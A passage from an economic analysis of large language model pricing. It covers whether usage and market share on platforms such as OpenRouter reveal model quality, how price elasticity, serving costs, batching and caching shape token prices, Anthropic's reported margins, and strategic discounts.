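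Others find some support for the paradox. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that customers built very cheap models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash into many products and ended up using far more tokens, but the researchers do not test whether price was the cause. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a halving of the token price. In the simulation, developers respond by building more complicated systems that call models more often, and total spending rises. The mechanism is plausible, but the result comes from the simulation's assumptions, not from observed purchases.

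Over longer periods, prices have fallen and usage has grown enormously. Borri and colleagues had data on what customers paid after caching, which Demirer and colleagues lacked. Borri and colleagues found that the average price paid per token fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. It fell by about 30% during 2025, although list prices weighted by usage looked steady that year.

But usage grows quickly even when prices don't move. In Lisk's data, weekly tokens tripled in six months while the prices of individual models hardly changed, as new customers arrived and better models came out. Anyone who simply compares usage before and after a price change would attribute all of that growth to the price. Demirer and colleagues allow that a Jevons effect could appear over several years, as firms take time to decide how to use AI. Nobody has yet separated that slow response from the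 effect of better models, so rising spending isn't evidence that cheaper tokens caused the increase.

### What a jump in usage says about capability

Luna's usage rose nearly fourteenfold between mid-July and mid-August, although OpenAI had presumably not changed the model. In a ranking by tokens, it would have overtaken models that were still just as far ahead of it in capability. A promotion can raise a model's usage ranking faster than most real improvements do.

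If the outsider knew the elasticity, they could correct for this by calculating how much usage each model would have at the same price. Suppose one model costs ten times as much as another and the two have equal usage. At equal prices, the more expensive model would have about 13 times the usage of the other if the elasticity is 1.1, and 79 times if it is 1.9. It would lead in both cases, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the elasticity.

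When the more expensive model has less usage, it is unclear even which model would be used more at equal prices. If the more expensive model has a twentieth of the cheaper model's tokens, at equal prices it would have about 0.6 times the cheaper model's usage with Luna's elasticity and about 4 times with Terra's.

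## Inferring a model's quality from its market share

Estimating how much two models would sell at equal prices is a simple case of a standard method in economics, which measures a product's quality as the part of its demand that its price doesn't explain. Steven Berry set out the method in 1994, and Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes applied it to the car industry in 1995. In 2010, Amit Khandelwal applied it to US imports, counting one country's goods as better than another's if they cost more and sold just as well.

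### How the method works

Suppose each job goes to the model that its buyer finds most attractive. Attractiveness has three parts: the model's quality, which is the same for everyone, a penalty for its price, and a random part for the buyer's own needs and tastes. Under a convenient assumption about how the random part varies, each model's share of the jobs follows a simple formula:

ln(share) = quality − *a* × ln(price) + constant

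Here *a* is how strongly buyers respond to price. For a model with a small share of the market, it is about the size of the price elasticity. The constant is the same for every model on sale at one time, so it drops out when an outsider compares two of them:

quality gap = ln(ratio of shares) + *a* × ln(ratio of prices)

Berry's method works backwards from observed market shares, solving for the qualities that reproduce them exactly. A model that sells more than its price predicts gets a higher quality estimate. The exact fit doesn't show that the estimates measure only quality, because anything else that raises sales also raises them.

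If *a* is 0, price doesn't matter and the model with the most tokens ranks first. If *a* is 1, the model with the most revenue ranks first, since share times price is proportional to revenue. These rankings can differ a lot. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) reports that premium models cost 10 to 30 times as much as others and take most of the spending on the marketplace, but not most of the tokens.

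The constant depends on the outside option, which is every job that goes to no model in the data because the buyer uses another seller, a person or nothing at all. The constant cancels when comparing two models in the same week, but not when following one model over time. For example, Lisk assumes that the market is always twice the size of OpenRouter's usage, which removes the platform's growth from the estimates, including any growth that came from models getting better. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) is more cautious and works out the range of elasticities and demand shocks that remain possible when the outside share is unobserved.

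### Closed against open-weight models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) used prices and token counts collected from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens, and customers paid about six times as much per token for them as for open-weight models. Closed models therefore had four times the share of open-weight models, so at equal prices they would sell 4 × 6^*a* times as many tokens.

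The table shows the result for four values of *a*. The last column expresses the same lead as the price ratio at which the two groups would sell equally.

| Value of *a* | Where it comes from | Closed usage at equal prices, relative to open-weight | Price ratio that would equalize usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Lisk's estimate for switching between the two groups | 6 times | 4,300 to 1 |
| 0.55 | All listings of open-weight models on the same day | 11 times | 75 to 1 |
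| 1.1 | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 29 times | 21 to 1 |
| 1.9 | The GPT-5.6 Terra discount | 120 times | 12 to 1 |

Closed models come out ahead in every row, as they must, because they cost more and sold more. The size of the lead is another matter. A higher *a* makes the lead look larger when measured in usage and smaller when measured in money, so without a good estimate of *a* it isn't even clear what a "large" lead would be. (Nobody should believe the figure of 4,300. It extrapolates far beyond any price difference in the data.)

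The most obvious choice, 1.1, is probably the wrong one for this comparison, because it measures switching between hosts of the same model. Lisk's model instead puts closed and open-weight models in separate groups, called nests:

ln(share) − ln(outside share) = quality − 0.21 × ln(price) + 0.78 × ln(share within the group)

The coefficient of 0.78 measures how similar buyers find the products within a group. At 0, the groups wouldn't matter and the formula would reduce to the simple one above. Because customers rarely switch between the groups, a 1% price cut on every closed model would raise closed usage by only about 0.2% relative to open-weight usage. Removing a sixfold price gap would therefore raise the ratio only from 4 to about 6. Lisk's other workable assumptions about the size of the market give a ratio between 5 and 6. The estimate is rough, but it measures switching between closed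 and open-weight models, which is the relevant kind here.

The group totals also don't show how many models each group contains. Khandelwal had the same problem with countries and used population to correct for it, because a large country exports more partly by making more varieties. By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had counted 434 open-weight and 217 closed models on OpenRouter. On those counts, the average closed model's lead over the average open-weight model would be about twice the closed group's lead over the open-weight group.

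Market shares are unstable. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models rose from 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. With *a* at 1.1 and the price gap fixed at six, the estimated lead of closed models would fall from 22 times to 9 and return to 22 within a year. They attribute the second swing to popular closed models from xAI, especially the cheap Grok Code Fast 1, so it doesn't show that closed models in general pulled ahead. In a 2026 snapshot by Tunguz, open-weight models had 69% of the tokens, which would cut the lead to about 3 on the same assumptions. Some of that decline may be real, since open-weight models have improved. But Tunguz also notes that each new open-weight release sets off large-scale testing, which raises token counts before users have decided whether to keep the model.

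### Named models

The same arithmetic works for individual models. Aubakirova and colleagues published the average price paid and the total usage of several models on OpenRouter, mostly for the year to November 2025. The table converts these into usage at equal prices, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet set to 100.

| Model | Price paid per million tokens | Tokens as sold (*a* = 0) | *a* = 1.1 | *a* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
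| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.39 | 48 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | $34.07 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks above DeepSeek V3 by tokens but below it after adjusting for price. GPT-4 ranks far below both models if the elasticity is 1.1 and far above them if it is 1.9. The ranking of any two models with very different prices therefore depends on the elasticity, which nobody knows well.

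Pairs with nearly equal prices don't have this problem, because the price term almost vanishes whatever *a* is. But the method ranks both such pairs here in the wrong order. It puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, slightly ahead of GPT-5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly ahead of its successor. The most likely reason is that the older models had more time to accumulate tokens, and GPT-5 Pro had only just come out. Using a single week's tokens for every model would avoid that error, though many people would still be trying out a new model in its first weeks.

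### What else counts as quality

Nagle and Yue give an example in which inferred quality and benchmark scores rank two models in opposite order. In summer 2025 the open-weight model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 52% against 46% on a coding benchmark. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had orders of magnitude more usage. If its usage was 100 times Qwen's, then with *a* at 1.1 it would sell about 1,400 times as much as Qwen at equal prices.

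Nagle and Yue simulated replacing each closed model with a cheaper open-weight model that scored higher on benchmarks, wherever one existed. In the simulation, spending on OpenRouter fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and the replacement rule. Most of the money was therefore going to models that had a cheaper rival with better benchmark scores.

Nagle and Yue also regressed the log of each model's token usage in July 2025 on its price, its benchmark scores and whether it was open-weight. At a given price and score, open-weight models had 63% to 88% less usage, so closed models had roughly three to eight times as much. The sample ranged from 82 to 264 models, depending on which scores were available. The difference is not statistically significant in versions of the regression that let the relationship between benchmark scores and usage differ between open and closed models. They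 describe the result as a correlation, not a causal effect, because price is correlated with factors the regression omits.

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why customers choose closed models over open-weight ones, and only one is plainly about capability. Closed models may be better at things that benchmarks miss, such as avoiding made-up facts. Other reasons have little to do with how well a model works. A company may have tuned its prompts to one model and not want to redo them. It may want an established seller to hold responsible for problems. Its managers may not know about a newer model, or may wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors. Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons, and nobody can do so from market shares and prices alone.

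Reliability is harder to classify. A model that is often unavailable is worse for customers, but the cause is the seller's machines, and the same model would be no more capable on better ones.

### One number for buyers who want different things

The simple formula assigns each model a single quality, which is the same for every buyer apart from random variation. Usage on OpenRouter doesn't fit that assumption. Demirer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, the best available model scored more than 70 on the Artificial Analysis Index, yet 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 60 or less. They found a similar concentration below the frontier on Microsoft Azure.

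The prices customers paid varied even more than the scores did. Over 30 days in late 2025, the average price per million input tokens was $1.40 for search engine optimization, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The lead in programming passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 to 4 to 4.5 soon after each release, until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took it. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve categories.

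A large market share can be misleading, as it is in translation. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration in each category by adding up the squares of the models' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 when one model has everything. Translation came close to 8,000, which is only possible if one model has nearly 80% of the tokens or more. This was the most dominant position in any category, yet customers chose cheap, low-scoring models for translation. The leading model may well have been the best choice for that work, but that doesn't mean it was a strong model.

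Customers also use different developers' models for different things. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than 80% of Claude's tokens went to programming and technology, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Market shares can therefore change when customers' uses change, even if the models stay the same. Suppose one model has 60% of programming tokens and 10% of roleplay tokens, and another has 10% of programming and 60% of roleplay. If programming grows from a quarter of all tokens to half, and roleplay makes up the rest, the first model goes from less than half the second's usage to the same usage.

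Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes dealt with this in the car market by letting buyers differ in how much they cared about price and each feature. For example, a family might care more about space, while a student might care more about price. Their method estimates how these tastes vary across the population, which makes the predicted switching much more realistic. But when tastes vary, there is no longer a single quality ranking to recover, since the better AI model for a software company can be the worse one for a translation agency.

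### What happens when a new model arrives

Studying new releases can avoid some of these difficulties. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin examined several releases using OpenRouter data and found that the new models gained users quickly, with usage settling within weeks. Some mostly took usage from existing models, while others mostly brought in new usage.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues extended the work to six releases on OpenRouter. For each, they plotted daily tokens for the new model and the five most popular existing models, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost exactly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 displaced 3.7 in the same way, although many customers stayed with the older model. When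 Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap rather than especially capable, total usage grew and usage of rival models held steady.

The Sonnet releases are probably the best evidence that usage can reveal capability. Sonnet 4 came from the same developer as Sonnet 3.7 and launched with the same brand, price and terms. Trust, privacy and price therefore can't explain why customers switched, so the most natural explanation is that they found the new model better. Some may have simply assumed that a newer version was an improvement, or used an app that changed its default, but a comparison between Claude and DeepSeek leaves many more rival explanations. However, this evidence only ranks a developer's model against its own predecessor, and few people doubted which of those was better.

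The plots have no comparison group, so they can isolate the effect of a release only if nothing else changed usage at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a problem case because Google released a limited experimental version about ten days before the full launch, which left no single date on which to look for a jump. Usage of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 levelled off as Gemini grew, but Demirer and colleagues found no sharp break that would tie this to the release.

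### Habit and retention

Once a firm has picked a model, it mostly sticks with it. In Microsoft's data on Azure customers, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. The share using several had risen from about a quarter to nearly a half in two years, but most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues think the others were mainly experiments. (whoisnnamdi describes these firms as OpenRouter users, but they are Azure customers.)

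The formula treats a billion tokens as many separate choices, each made by comparing the models on offer. But if one large firm chose a model last year and has used it since, its billion tokens reflect a single choice among the models available then. Such cases weaken the link between market share and quality.

Aubakirova and colleagues argue that loyalty is a sign of capability. They grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model and counted how many still used it later. About 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude Sonnet 4 in May were still using it five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. They think such loyal groups form when a model is the first to solve a problem and users build their systems around it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal early group.

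Retention adds information that market share misses. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most used models on the marketplace, yet its users left quickly, which is consistent with people choosing it for its low price. But Aubakirova and colleagues give two reasons for staying, the model's fit to the job and the effort of rebuilding a working system, and their data can't separate the two. Early users may also be more committed developers than late ones. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back after trying alternatives, which is better evidence of a real preference because habit alone wouldn't bring them back. The researchers work for OpenRouter or its investor a16z, so they have an interest in showing that OpenRouter's data predict which models will last.

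### Whose usage the data cover

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for model access. That 1% is not a random sample, because developers differ in how much of their sales go through OpenRouter. In the week of 14 September 2025, Anthropic's models brought in $2.70 million through OpenRouter, Google's $831,000 and OpenAI's $359,000. With *a* near 1, Anthropic's inferred quality would be seven or eight times OpenAI's. But Nagle and Yue's figures also imply that OpenRouter carried only about 0.3% of OpenAI's API revenue, since most of its customers buy directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft. Unless OpenRouter's share of Anthropic's revenue is similarly small, the comparison mostly reflects where customers buy access.

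Nagle and Yue argue that the bias in their data favours open-weight models. People who choose a marketplace that makes switching easy should be more willing than others to try alternatives, so the preference for closed models is probably stronger elsewhere. That is plausible for API customers, but the data leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

Azure covers larger and more established firms. According to Demirer and colleagues, its service handled 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. But during the period they studied, Azure sold closed models from OpenAI and xAI and none from Anthropic, so Claude's share there was zero regardless of its quality. These data can therefore be used to compare OpenAI's models with one another, but they provide almost no information about Claude.

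Free use causes a different problem, because the formula uses the logarithm of price, which is undefined at zero. Applying the list price to free tokens instead overstates the model's quality. If half of a model's tokens are free, counting them at the list price doubles its measured usage at that price. Demirer and colleagues leave out free requests where they can, but acknowledge that some error remains. Free access can have a large effect on the data. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens for much of 2025, until some consumer apps began offering one of its models for free. Technology, roleplay and academic work then all took a larger share.

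### Judging models without their names

Some developers test models on OpenRouter under false names before launch. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 there for free as "Optimus Alpha". Users couldn't rely on OpenAI's reputation, so their usage was a better measure of the model's own quality. In principle, an outsider could measure the value of the brand by comparing usage before and after users learned that OpenAI had made the model. But the price also rose from zero to the full rate, and some people use unnamed models because they enjoy guessing who made them. Demirer and colleagues treat Optimus Alpha and GPT-4.1 as two separate models and don't attempt the comparison.

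LMArena's votes allow a cleaner test than market data. Voters choose between two answers before learning which models wrote them, so neither brand nor price can influence the result. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) applies the same kind of demand model to these votes and lets tastes vary with the request.

In blind comparisons, voters generally preferred models with higher benchmark scores. Among models with equal scores, they liked reasoning models less, which Caoui attributes to slower answers. High scores on coding benchmarks made a model more popular for programming and mathematics but less popular for writing and conversation. Tone, readability and formatting also affected votes. Caoui estimates that users' benefit from these models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and that more capable models account for 61% of the gain for the average user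 and 71% for coding, with most of the rest coming from style. Caoui also notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after launching the more capable GPT-5 because many users missed the older model's manner.

LMArena's ratings give a rough check on how much of the closed models' lead remains when voters don't know which model wrote each answer. The ratings work like the market-share formula, and a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one that a voter prefers the higher-rated model. Nagle and Yue report that open-weight models reached about 97% of closed models' ratings. On a typical rating of 1,400, that is a gap of about 40 points, so a voter would prefer the closed model's answer about 56% of the time, or odds of 1.3 to 1.

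The smallest lead in the earlier table, 6 times the usage at equal prices, corresponds to about 300 points, more than the 275 points between the best- and worst-rated models in Lisk's data. The two scales needn't match exactly, because a random vote on one answer is noisier than a company's choice of supplier, and a small advantage per answer could decide every such choice. LMArena's voters also judge single replies, and closed models may have a larger advantage when an agent has to finish a day's programming. Even so, a gap this large suggests that much of what the market-share method counts as quality comes from something other than better answers.

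## What serving cost contributes to price

Inferring quality from market share means taking prices as given. But sellers set prices partly by what a model costs to run, and equally capable models can have very different running costs. An outsider who infers capability from price therefore needs to know how much of a price difference comes from cost, and whether a model that costs more to run is more capable.

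### From a rented chip to the cost of a token

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Developers of closed models don't publish the second number. For an open-weight model, an outsider can estimate it from the published model design and chip specifications.

Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 70 of the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100 chips. Together, the chips can read about 26,800 gigabytes a second from memory. An H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October 2026, so the server costs $21.92 an hour at that price.

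To produce each token of an answer, the chips have to read all the parameters and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far. In this model the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token of conversation, or 3.3 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens. Reading all this from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it determines how fast the chips produce tokens.

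Sellers save money by serving many requests together, which engineers call batching. The server reads the parameters once and uses them for the next token of every answer in the batch, though it still has to read each conversation's cache separately:

time per step = (parameters + requests × cache per request) / reading speed

The server reads 73.3 gigabytes in 2.7 milliseconds to produce one token for a single request, and 280 gigabytes in 10.4 milliseconds to produce 64 tokens for 64 requests. The table gives the cost for conversations of 10,000 tokens.

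| Requests served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per hour for all users | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 366 | 1.3 million | $16.65 |
| 12 | 245 | 10.6 million | $2.07 |
| 64 | 96 | 22.1 million | $0.99 |
| 128 | 55 | 25.2 million | $0.87 |

The same model on the same machine costs 19 times as much per token with one user as with 128. These best-case figures exclude delays in passing data between chips and time spent processing new prompts, and they apply to a server that is never idle. If the server is idle half the time, every cost in the table doubles.

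Prompt length affects serving cost almost as much as batching does. A 50,000-token conversation has a cache of 16.4 gigabytes, so only 34 such conversations fit in memory at once. When 32 are served together, a million output tokens cost $4.22, more than four times the cost with 64 shorter conversations. This is probably one reason that GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost more per token above a certain prompt length.

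Input is cheaper because the server processes thousands of prompt tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit instead. Each input token takes about 140 billion operations. If the server reaches half its peak speed, it processes about 57,000 input tokens a second, at a cost of $0.11 per million. Output then costs about nine times as much as input in the 64-request case. Prices differ by less. Demirer and colleagues found that the median model's output price was three times its input price, and that half of models had ratios between 2 and 5. Models with higher benchmark scores had higher ratios.

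For a cache read, the seller pays only to store and move the data, because the computation is already done. Woolf lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.0028 per million cache reads, a ratio of 2%. For Claude Fable 5, the ratio was 10% in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it cut its cache-read price by 75% and kept its other prices the same. The cost of reading a cache seems unlikely to have fallen 75% in under three months while all other costs stayed the same, so the earlier price was probably well above cost.

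Sellers also charge for speed. OpenAI offers a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic offers one for Claude Opus 5.5. Both answer up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI says fast mode doesn't change the model's intelligence. In the table, cutting the batch from 64 requests to 12 makes each answer 2.6 times as fast and costs 2.1 times as much. The close match is partly luck, since neither company publishes its batch sizes and they may get the speed some other way. But it shows that a seller can have a good reason to double a price when the model's capability hasn't changed.

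### One model, many hosts

Price should be closest to serving cost when many firms sell the same model, but only a few open-weight models have many sellers. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 137 open-weight models with one host, 32 with two, and 14 with at least ten.

Even with several hosts, prices differ a lot. The standard deviation of hosts' prices reached 1.7 times the average (see the section on hedonic regressions), though that is the maximum, not a typical value. A single expensive host can produce a ratio that high. If nine hosts charge $0.20 for a model and a tenth charges roughly 13 times as much, the ratio is about 1.7.

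Some of the spread reflects real differences in service. Demirer and colleagues compared each host's speed with that of the slowest host of the same model. About 29% were at most 1.5 times as fast, and 14% were more than five times as fast. Hosts varied by a similar amount in how long they took to begin answering.

Faster hosts charged more. In the rough cost calculation, serving eight requests at a time instead of 128 makes each answer about five times as fast and costs about three times as much per token. Speed could therefore explain many of the price differences between hosts, but not why one host charged 13 times as much as the rest. Hosts also pay different amounts for their chips and keep them busy to different degrees. Some may run compressed versions of the model, and storing the parameters in half the space would cut the cost in the 12-request case by about a third.

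These prices are useful evidence about cost, though the differences between them don't indicate capability. Unless the cheapest host is losing money, its price is an upper limit on what the model costs to run. If two open-weight models each have many hosts, the ratio of their typical prices is a fair guide to the ratio of their serving costs, but not to which model is better.

### How much of an 80% cut efficiency can explain

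OpenAI presented its price cuts of 30 July 2026 as savings passed on to customers. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before, describes how engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to rewrite the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and related work reduced serving costs by 20%.

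Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. When the main model accepts proposed tokens, the server gets more than one token each time it reads the parameters. The experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient.

If the two gains are separate and both apply fully to GPT-5.6 Luna, its cost per token fell to 0.80 / 1.15, or about 70%, of its previous level. Passing on the whole saving would have cut Luna's input price from $1.00 to $0.70 per million tokens, but OpenAI cut it to $0.20.

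If OpenAI still covers its serving cost at the new price, Luna's input now costs at most $0.20 per million tokens to serve. By the published figures, it cost at most $0.29 before the gains, so the launch price was at least 3.5 times cost. If the launch price was closer to cost than that, either costs fell much further than the published figures or OpenAI now sells Luna at a loss.

The 30% estimate of the saving may be too high, because speculative decoding helps only with output and some of the gains may have come before OpenAI set the launch price. It may also be too low, because OpenAI reports a dramatic saving from distributing requests better across its machines but gives no figure for it.

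The differences within the family are harder to explain by efficiency. On the same day, Terra's price fell 20% and Sol's didn't change. Better low-level programs and fuller machines should help all three models. The 20% figure would fit Terra's cut well, but it can't also explain Luna's 80% cut and Sol's unchanged price. Woolf points to competition. On a chart that OpenAI published of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

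Other savings make a finished task cheaper without changing the price per token. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to finish tasks in fewer tokens. Its coding agent adds new text only at the end of a conversation, so everything before it can come from the cache, and by default it limits the output of any one tool to 10,000 tokens.

In September, Anthropic similarly attributed the lower price of Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computing than its predecessor, according to the launch announcement quoted by Woolf. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the saving. Input and output prices fell by 20% and the cache-read price by 60%, so a uniform saving in computing can't fully explain the cuts. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical work costs 40% less than on Opus 5, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens per task.

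Opus 5.5 is also more capable than Opus 5, so the lower price was not a sign of a weaker model. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

### Does a high price mean a large model?

A weaker claim is that price reveals a model's size, and that size reveals its capability. The best evidence for it is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI launched in February 2025 as its largest chat model yet. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's benchmarks, so the larger and more expensive model was also the more capable one.

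But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost $1.10 and $4.40, beat GPT-4.5 on mathematics and science in the same set of results. OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8, with results similar to or better than GPT-4.5's on many tasks, and removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025. GPT-4.5's price reflected its size fairly well, but size was a poor guide to how it compared with models that OpenAI had trained differently.

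In November 2025, Anthropic cut its Opus price from $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*). In Anthropic's results, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's Codex 5.1 Max at fixing real software bugs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes a customer who found that it needed fewer steps and tokens than the cheaper Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the price may have fallen because Opus 4.5 was much smaller than Opus 4.1, ran on better chips or sold at a lower markup.

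The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5 got its highest score on a test of engineering skill by trying many solutions in parallel and picking the best. Without that method, it tied with the strongest human candidate instead of beating them. The price per token was the same either way. Capability on a hard task therefore depends partly on how many tokens the customer is willing to buy, which the price per token doesn't reflect.

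Knowing a model's exact serving cost wouldn't reveal its size, because a change in batch size can easily hide the effect of doubling the model. In the example above, doubling the parameters to 140 gigabytes nearly doubles the cost when the server handles one request at a time. With 64 requests at once, it raises the cost by only a quarter, from $0.99 to $1.24, if the caches stay the same size (in practice, larger models tend to have larger caches).

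Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them per token. It needs a lot of memory, but the computation per token is closer to that of a much smaller model.

Commentators often estimate the sizes of models when developers don't publish them. Woolf, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as similar in size to Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 as much larger than Opus 5. If such estimates rest partly on price, they aren't independent evidence that price follows size. Woolf also says that Opus 5 beat the supposedly larger Fable 5 on some benchmarks.

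The claim holds up better among models that one developer releases together. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna rank in the same order by capability and launch price, and presumably by size. OpenAI designed the range that way, so the prices reflect its own ranking of the models, which outsiders can usually work out without looking at prices.

### Gross margins at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to guess at frontier developers' margins. Anthropic's 26 October filing for a stock market listing includes revenue and computing costs. Analysts have calculated very different margins from it because they count different costs.

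The highest margin figure is 85%, which appears in the title of *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by Palazzolo of the news site The Information. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* recounts a discussion in which analysts at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the gross margin on inference (running the models) at 85% and the margin on computing at 41%. 许 stresses that these are separate measures.

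Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and spending of $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure. That leaves 42% of revenue, down from 52% in the second quarter. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Training new models is presumably much of the other spending. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the public filing, estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44% from data on computing.

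Both kinds of figure can be right. If serving took 15% of third-quarter revenue, it cost about $2.5 billion, and the other $7.3 billion in costs went to training, research and whatever else the total includes. The 85% of revenue left after serving is the relevant figure for token prices, since a developer's training costs don't depend on how many tokens it sells.

An 85% margin means the price is 6.7 times the serving cost. Two rough checks suggest this is believable. The first uses the finding that, in late 2025, open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. If hosts sold the open-weight models at cost, and closed models cost the same to run, closed models would have had margins of about 87%. But hosts presumably make some profit, which would make the real margin higher, and closed models may cost more to run, which would make it lower.

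The second check uses power capacity. According to 许, Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a megawatt powers about 700 of them. Renting 700 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour costs about $17 million, which leaves a margin of about 72% on $60 million of revenue. To reach 85%, Anthropic would have to pay about half that rent for its computing. That is plausible, because it buys on long contracts and runs its models on several kinds of chip, including Google's and Amazon's own.

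Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from sales through other companies. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each or pays them, and it hadn't filed its contracts to buy computing from them.

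Suppose a cloud company sells $10 of Claude tokens, keeps $2, and the tokens cost $1.50 to serve. Anthropic's gross margin is 85% if it counts the $2 as a sales expense, 65% if it counts the $2 as a cost of providing the service, and 81% if it records only the $8 it receives as revenue. These amounts are invented, but the choice of accounting method could change the real margin by a similar amount.

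The third quarter also shows that price needn't follow cost in the short run, since token prices fell while some of the computing behind them got more expensive. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third.

A company's overall margin doesn't show how much of the price gap between two of its models comes from cost and how much from markup. Fable 5.2's price per token is twice that of Opus 5.5. An average margin of 85% is consistent with an 85% margin on each model, with Fable costing twice as much to run. It is also consistent with equal running costs and margins of 80% on Opus and 90% on Fable. The published accounts don't break costs down by model.

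## Subsidies, price wars and other strategic pricing

Serving cost accounts for part of a token's price, and the seller decides the rest. A developer may copy a rival's price, keep an old price on a much better model, or charge less than the most profitable price to win customers. An outsider who infers capability from price would be wrong in each case.

### Launch discounts and free trials

Anthropic temporarily priced Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, down from the standard $3 and $15. The discount was due to end on 31 August 2026, but Anthropic made it permanent on 10 August, 11 days after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna.

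Customers paid $2 for the same model the whole time. But *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's formal rate card, states that promotional pricing is not a list price. A researcher who collected prices from rate cards would presumably have recorded $3 in July and a one-third cut in August, while one who used the website would have recorded no change.

The baseline also matters for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it cost 50% less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is relative to a temporary offer. Compared with the predecessor's standard price, input was 60% cheaper and output 67% cheaper.

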